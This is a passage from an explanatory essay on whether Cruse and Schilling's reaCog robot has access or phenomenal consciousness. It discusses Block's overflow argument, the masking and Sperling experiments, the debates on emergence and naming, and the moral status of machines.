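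Access therefore depends on which processes can use a piece of information. It doesn't depend on the exact wiring, because networks with and without loops can make information available to the same processes. Input and output alone don't establish access, and the household test checks only those. A table containing the right answers for all 100 combinations would pass it, so the experimenter also has to know how the robot arrives at its answers.

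## Can experience be set aside?

Looking inside a network can show which processes use a piece of information, but not whether the network has experiences. Cruse and Schilling leave that question open and argue that researchers can study what attention, intention or consciousness does in a system without first settling whether it feels anything.

### One phenomenon, two descriptions

Their argument starts from *monism*, the view that mind and brain are a single thing that people describe in two ways. If a needle pricks a woman's finger, a scientist could in principle record all the nerve activity that follows, and she could look at the recording herself. It would be nothing like the pain. For Cruse and Schilling, the recording and the pain are still two aspects of the same event. The argument then goes roughly like this:

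1. Experience accompanies some kinds of neural activity but not others. Under anaesthesia, for example, neural systems remain active while experience stops.
2. The kinds that it accompanies, which nobody has yet identified, also have functions in the brain.
3. Since experience and this activity are one phenomenon, any change in experience comes with a change in function.
4. Researchers can therefore study the functions and leave open why experience accompanies them.

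Most of the evidence for the first premise is about timing. In 1964 Libet and colleagues stimulated people's cortex directly and found that people reported feeling something only after the stimulation had lasted about half a second. Under Bloch's law, from 1885, the apparent strength of a brief stimulus depends on its intensity multiplied by its duration. A flash of 100 units for 20 milliseconds should look as bright as one of 50 units for 40 milliseconds, because both products are 2,000. Cruse and Schilling infer that the brain adds up input over time until the total reaches a threshold.

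In 2015 Cruse and Schilling used this idea in a small model of masking, in which people press a button for a briefly shown shape but report seeing only the shape that follows it. In the model, each stimulus drives a unit that adds up its input, with a lower threshold for movement and a higher one for experience. To use invented numbers, suppose a unit gains one point per millisecond and the thresholds are 20 and 60. If the first shape appears for 30 milliseconds, its unit reaches 30 before the second shape suppresses it, so the first shape triggers the movement but isn't experienced.

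In Cruse and Schilling's 2013 account, a process could inhibit its rivals only after crossing the higher threshold. In their 2015 model, inhibition starts with the stimulus, and they describe no effect of crossing the higher threshold apart from experience itself. Removing that threshold would apparently leave the units' behavior unchanged.

### Functions missing from the list

Cruse and Schilling's 2015 paper makes two claims about whether experience does anything, which seem contradictory but are compatible. They call the functional and phenomenal aspects of experience "two sides of one coin" and deny that a system could keep all its functions while losing the experience. Later they write that the phenomenal aspect has "per se no function". The temperature of a gas is similar. It adds nothing to the push of the moving molecules on the container walls, but nobody could remove it without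 changing their motion.

If the unknown neural activity has functions of its own, however, a network without it may lack those functions too. Nobody could have built this activity into reaCog on purpose, because nobody knows what it is. Either reaCog has it by luck and the robot has experiences, or reaCog lacks it and may also lack part of what consciousness does in people. Cruse and Schilling concede that if a system met all the functional criteria without having experiences, their list of functions would be incomplete.

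Their guesses about these functions make the second possibility more likely. They suggest a process that reaches experience may inhibit its rivals, draw on more of the brain's resources and store new information faster, perhaps after a single exposure. In reaCog, however, units inhibit one another at any level of activation, the winning module gains no extra resources, and the tested search network does not retain a solution after using it.

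Another of their speculations favours the first possibility. Cruse suggested in 2003 that experience might occur when a recurrent network approaches an attractor state. If so, reaCog might have experiences whenever its units settle into a stable pattern. The three-unit network described at the beginning might also have them as A beats B and C. Cruse and Schilling accept that any system with an attractor might then have experiences, but add that such a system could lack the other properties of consciousness.

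Researchers can therefore set experience aside when they check a network for one function at a time. For example, an engineer can check whether reaCog tests a step before making it, even without knowing whether reaCog has experiences. But nobody can yet say that a network performs every function that access performs in people.

### From function to experience

The reverse inference, from functions to experience, came up in a debate about insects. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have subjective experience because their brains, like the vertebrate midbrain, integrate information about the body and its surroundings to select actions. In *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016), Cruse and Schilling replied that reaCog has similar functions and can also plan ahead, which nobody had found in insects. By Barron and Klein's reasoning, the robot should have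 experiences too.

Cruse and Schilling think the inference fails in both cases. They argue that the masking experiment shows that, even in people, a process can run with or without experience. This is consistent with their view that experience and function are inseparable, because that view concerns the whole set of functions rather than any single one. Someone who presses the button without seeing the first shape can't describe it, so her overall functional state differs from that of someone who saw it. Sharing one function with a person is therefore weak evidence of experience, though they think a system that shared all of them would have to have it.

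Klein and Barron (2016), in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, denied that they simply define experience as a type of integrated information processing. They were responding partly to *Avoid the hard problem*, a letter in whose title Schilling and Cruse (2016) called the use of mental simulation for prediction "already a crucial step".

The "hard problem" is David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Cruse and Schilling propose studying people, who can report their experiences, until researchers can predict which neural conditions produce them. They expect the hard problem to fade at that point, as the puzzle of life did. Vitalists thought that living matter needed a special force, and biologists dropped the idea when they could explain life without it. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether mechanisms could perform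 functions such as reproduction. He thinks the hard problem would remain even after someone had explained all the functions.

### Seeing more than one can report

Block argues that a study of access could miss some experience altogether. His main argument, from 2007, relies on experiments in which people seem to see more than they can report. In 1960 George Sperling showed people rows of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters but often said they had seen them all. When Sperling played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate which row to report, people could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know the row in advance, they must have retained about three letters from each, or nine of the twelve. If the tone came a second later, most of this advantage disappeared.

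Rogier Landman and colleagues found something similar in 2003 with eight rectangles. After a blank interval the rectangles reappeared, and people had to say whether one of them had changed its orientation. If a pointer to the relevant rectangle came only after the second picture, people performed as if they had retained about four. If it came during the blank interval, even more than a second after the first picture had gone, the estimate was six or seven. Such estimates allow for guessing. Someone who retains four of the eight and guesses about the others would be right in

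$$\frac{4}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{4}{8} = 75\%$$

of trials, while someone who retains seven would be right in about 94 per cent.

Block concluded that people experience all or nearly all the items as specific shapes, although the working memory that supplies reasoning and report holds only about four. In his terms, experience *overflows* access. He also suggested that strong activity in visual areas might be enough for experience even when other activity is broadcast instead.

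One objection is that each letter was accessible, because people could have named it if the tone had signaled its row. Block answers that they could not access all the letters together. reaCog has the same limit, since its search can select any of many modules but only one at a time. Nobody would take this as evidence that the robot experiences the modules it hasn't selected. Block's case therefore depends heavily on people's statements that they saw all the letters.

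These statements may be unreliable. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider put distorted, letter-like shapes into rows that people did not have to report. People often thought they had seen only real letters. They may have seen a few fragments clearly, formed a general impression of letters, and filled in the rest. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues found that drawing attention to the location of a faint pattern up to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared could make people see it. A late cue might therefore help create an experience rather than give access to one that people already had.

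The experiments show that the visual system briefly holds more than people can report. Researchers still disagree about whether people experience the surplus. If Block is right that they do, researchers can still study access by itself, but Cruse and Schilling would be wrong to treat experience as a property of access and metacognition rather than as a separate kind of consciousness.

### No consciousness without function

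Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued in 2011 that no experiment could support Block's kind of separation. In their thought experiment, a surgeon disconnects the colour-processing areas of a man's brain from everything else without damaging them. When the man looks at a red apple, these areas respond as before, but he says he sees no colour. A theory that places the experience of colour in these areas alone implies that he experiences red without knowing it. Cohen and Dennett object that nothing he says or does could count in favour of that claim.

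One reply uses Block's method, in which researchers identify the neural basis of experience in people whose reports they trust, then look for it in people who can't report. But the colour areas were connected to the rest of the brain in all the people whose reports were trusted, so these cases can't show whether that connection was part of the neural basis of experience.

Cruse and Schilling cite Cohen and Dennett in support of their own approach, but the two views are only partly compatible. If consciousness can't be separated from function, as Cohen and Dennett argue, a complete account of the functions would also answer the question about experience, so the question couldn't be set aside permanently.

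Dehaene finds Block's distinction misleading for a related reason. In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), he predicted that the idea of pure experience with no role in information processing would one day look as outdated as vitalism. For him, consciousness consists of global availability, so access consciousness isn't a lesser kind that leaves experience out. This sets a higher standard for reaCog, whose attention controller broadcasts no content. Calling its abilities "access only" would not make them a form of consciousness.

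David Rosenthal and Hakwan Lau instead require that people be aware of their own states. On Rosenthal's account, a perception of red can have a distinctive quality even when the perceiver is unaware of the perception, but then there is nothing it is like for her to have it. Lau's experiments provide some support. In 2006, he and Richard Passingham found two masking conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but reported seeing them more often in one than in the other. Good performance on a task therefore does not always show how much people are aware of.

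Cruse and Schilling take this view as a challenge to add metacognition to reaCog. They also deny that reaCog is a "first-order model" in Lau and Rosenthal's sense, because the attention controller sits above the modules and the system can't do without it. That doesn't show that reaCog is more than first-order, because a layer that switches on a module need not represent the robot as being in any particular state, just as a timer that switches on an oven doesn't represent the oven as being on. The second-order networks that bet on another network's answers come closer to this kind of representation.

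### Two conditions instead of two kinds

Mudrik and colleagues keep Block's two concepts but treat them as two conditions for conscious experience, not two kinds of consciousness. Information must be in a format that could have a distinctive quality for someone, and it must also be accessed. Fire similarly needs both fuel and oxygen, and neither is a kind of fire. On this view, content that meets only one condition is unconscious, so superblindsight, Block's imagined case of access without visual experience, would be unconscious visual processing.

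Mudrik and colleagues compare the theories of consciousness to two theories of colour vision. One explained colour vision by three types of receptor and the other by opposed pairs of colours, such as red and green. The two looked like rivals until researchers found that they described different stages of the same process. Mudrik and colleagues suggest that workspace theory may similarly explain access but not why red looks the way it does, while integrated information theory may explain why red looks that way but not access.

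They also separate access from report. Someone may have access to something she can't describe because her memory or vocabulary fails her. She can therefore perceive more than she reports, but she can't consciously perceive anything she lacks access to. If a participant in Sperling's experiment insists that she saw all the letters but names only four, both her claim and her performance are evidence to explain.

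This makes Mudrik and colleagues' dispute with Block partly verbal, because their access condition is easy to meet. It requires integration with other systems that allows "at least a minimal influence" on cognition or behaviour, and the letters that Block places beyond access may well have such an influence. The substantive disagreement is about content that can have no influence at all, which Block allows could be experienced and Mudrik and colleagues would call unconscious.

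reaCog easily meets such a condition too. The signal that a hind leg can't lift stops the robot and starts a search. Whether reaCog is conscious would then depend mainly on the other condition, and Mudrik and colleagues list the "right format" for experience among the open questions. Nor do they take a position on whether a machine with the same functions as a conscious person must be conscious. Their revision would change Cruse and Schilling's vocabulary more than their results. The robot could still have some forms of access, but nobody should call access alone a type of consciousness.

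### What emerged and what was built

Cruse and Schilling also claim that reaCog's mental properties emerged without anyone explicitly building them in. Gutknecht's 2015 commentary on their work, *The “Bottom-Up” Approach to Mental Life*, examines what "emerged" means here. In the strongest sense, an emergent property has causal powers of its own and cannot be predicted from a system's parts, even in principle. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim famously objected that if thirst always arises from a certain pattern of brain activity, that pattern already explains whatever thirst seemed to cause.

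Gutknecht found that Cruse and Schilling use "emergent" in two more modest senses. A property can be emergent because it surprises people who know the parts, or because the designers didn't explicitly build it. A property can be emergent in the second sense but not the first, since people may easily predict a property that no designer put there deliberately. Cruse and Schilling (2015) added a third sense in their reply, *The Bottom-Up Approach*, in which a property of the network is emergent if people can also describe it at another level. An engineer who knows every connection might notice that "intention" fits part of the robot's behaviour, although the word has no definition at the level of units.

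It makes a difference which sense applies to which property:

| Property | What the designers built | What they did not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Tripod gait | Rules linking neighbouring legs | The order in which all six legs step |
| Shortcut between food sources | Stored locations and a path integrator | The route from one source to the other |
| Planning | A body model, a switch and a search | The step that ends a particular deadlock |
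| Attention to a new behaviour | A layer that selects one module | Little apart from the name |

The gait and the shortcut are good examples of behaviour that nobody programmed directly. Planning is a mixed case, because the designers added parts for it but didn't store the solutions. The attention controller emerged only in the third sense. Cruse and Schilling built the layer to narrow the search and select one behaviour, which they call its "explicit function", and then named it an attention controller for that reason.

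Gutknecht proposed three constraints on explanations of this kind. The mechanism should be biologically plausible, researchers should still be able to understand it as the system grows, and there should be good criteria for deciding when a robot's behaviour matches an animal's. His example for the last was happiness. Cruse and Schilling had suggested that if the problem detector fired less readily, reaCog would take more risks, as happy people do. Gutknecht asked whether reaCog's risk-taking would be the same kind as a happy person's.

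Cruse and Schilling admitted that the example was sketchy and offered better ones from animals. Crayfish under stress avoid lit areas that they would normally explore. Serotonin also causes this avoidance, and drugs that reduce anxiety in mammals stop it. Fruit flies that repeatedly fail to escape from hot ground become passive, and Cruse and Schilling suggest that freezing the activity in reaCog's first search layer would imitate this. Gutknecht's question still applies to the robot, because it would match the flies only in becoming passive, whereas the crayfish match mammals in the cause, the behaviour and the response to drugs.

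On plausibility, they pointed out that some real neurons also work without electrical spikes. They doubted that larger systems would often become impossible to understand, partly because reaCog already appears to reach levels described by words such as "intention" and "consciousness". But the matching criteria are meant to decide whether these words fit reaCog.

Their reply also cites the journalist Manuela Lenzen's description of reaCog as a "concept clarifying machine". When a definition and the robot don't match, researchers can revise either one, which is useful as long as they don't revise the definition just so that the robot meets it. For instance, when Cruse and Schilling restated Goschke's account of voluntary action in terms of unpredictability, the definition became easier to meet but worse at picking out voluntary actions.

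### What a name adds

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned artificial intelligence researchers about names like "UNDERSTAND". A programmer who gives that name to the main loop of a program has assumed what the program was supposed to show. McDermott recommended using a meaningless label such as "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the loop understood something. He thought the program called General Problem Solver would have caused less excitement if its name had described how it searched.

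His test gives mixed results for reaCog. Suppose the attention controller were called G0034. It takes in noise and a signal about where the trouble is, its units inhibit one another, and the winning unit switches on a module that the current context excludes. Norman and Shallice might still recognise this as attention to action, but someone who thinks of attention as selecting what to perceive probably would not recognise it as attention. The term "body model" does better on the test, because an engineer can compare the network's predicted joint angles with the real ones.

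Cruse and Schilling avoid part of McDermott's complaint, since they describe the mechanism in detail and chose the name after designing it. But the name also affects what they infer. They call a module "cognitively attended" when the controller selects it, and then treat the modules it can select as possible elements of access consciousness. With neutral names, the conclusion would be that G0034 can switch on most of the modules. That supports a claim about flexible control, but calling it consciousness requires a further argument.

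### Moral status

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does and a chair does not. Many philosophers tie moral status to experience, especially the capacity to suffer. On this view, access by itself gives reaCog no moral status. If the robot can use information about a trapped leg but nothing feels bad to it, the trapped leg doesn't harm it. Someone who thinks that function and experience go together could still treat access as evidence of experience, although reaCog's few functions would be weak evidence.

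Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu gave access a larger role in 2009, when they discussed patients who seem to be in a vegetative state but show signs of consciousness. They argued that experience is enough to make a patient's welfare matter, but that the full moral status of a person requires a sophisticated kind of access consciousness, with abilities far beyond choosing a step.

Some views of harm don't require experience. Peter Carruthers argued in 1999 that the most basic mental harm is the frustration of a desire, and that a creature can be harmed this way even if its desires involve no felt experience. If he is right, the question for reaCog is whether it has desires. Its navigation network, Navinet, keeps heading for a food source after a detour, which is a little like wanting to get there. But Navinet can't weigh that goal against others or care about what happens when it arrives. If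 a goal that guides behaviour were enough for desire, a thermostat with a broken heater would come close to being harmed. A plausible view of this kind needs a stricter account of desire, just as access needs a stricter definition than availability to several processes.

A lack of access doesn't settle the matter either. If Block is right that experience can exceed access, an animal or a machine might suffer while being able to do very little with the information. Cruse and Schilling refer readers to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger on the ethics of building systems that might have experiences. Metzinger has since called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Cruse and Schilling's method can show what a robot does when it detects damage to a leg. If moral status depends on experience, people deciding whether they may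 damage the leg on purpose would also need to know whether the robot experiences anything, which the method leaves open.
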